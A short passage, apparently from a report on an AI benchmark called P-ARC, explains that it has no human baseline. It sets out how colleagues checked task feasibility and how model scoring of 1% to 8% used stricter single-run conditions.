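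There is no human score to compare with any of these figures. For P-ARC, the researchers only checked that the tasks were feasible. They showed each task to colleagues who had not written it, usually two or three, and kept it if at least one of them produced the correct output grid. The colleagues could make several attempts and usually needed one or two. The models scored between 1% and 8% on P-ARC, but they had to pass all five tests in a single run, and the researchers never required this of people.
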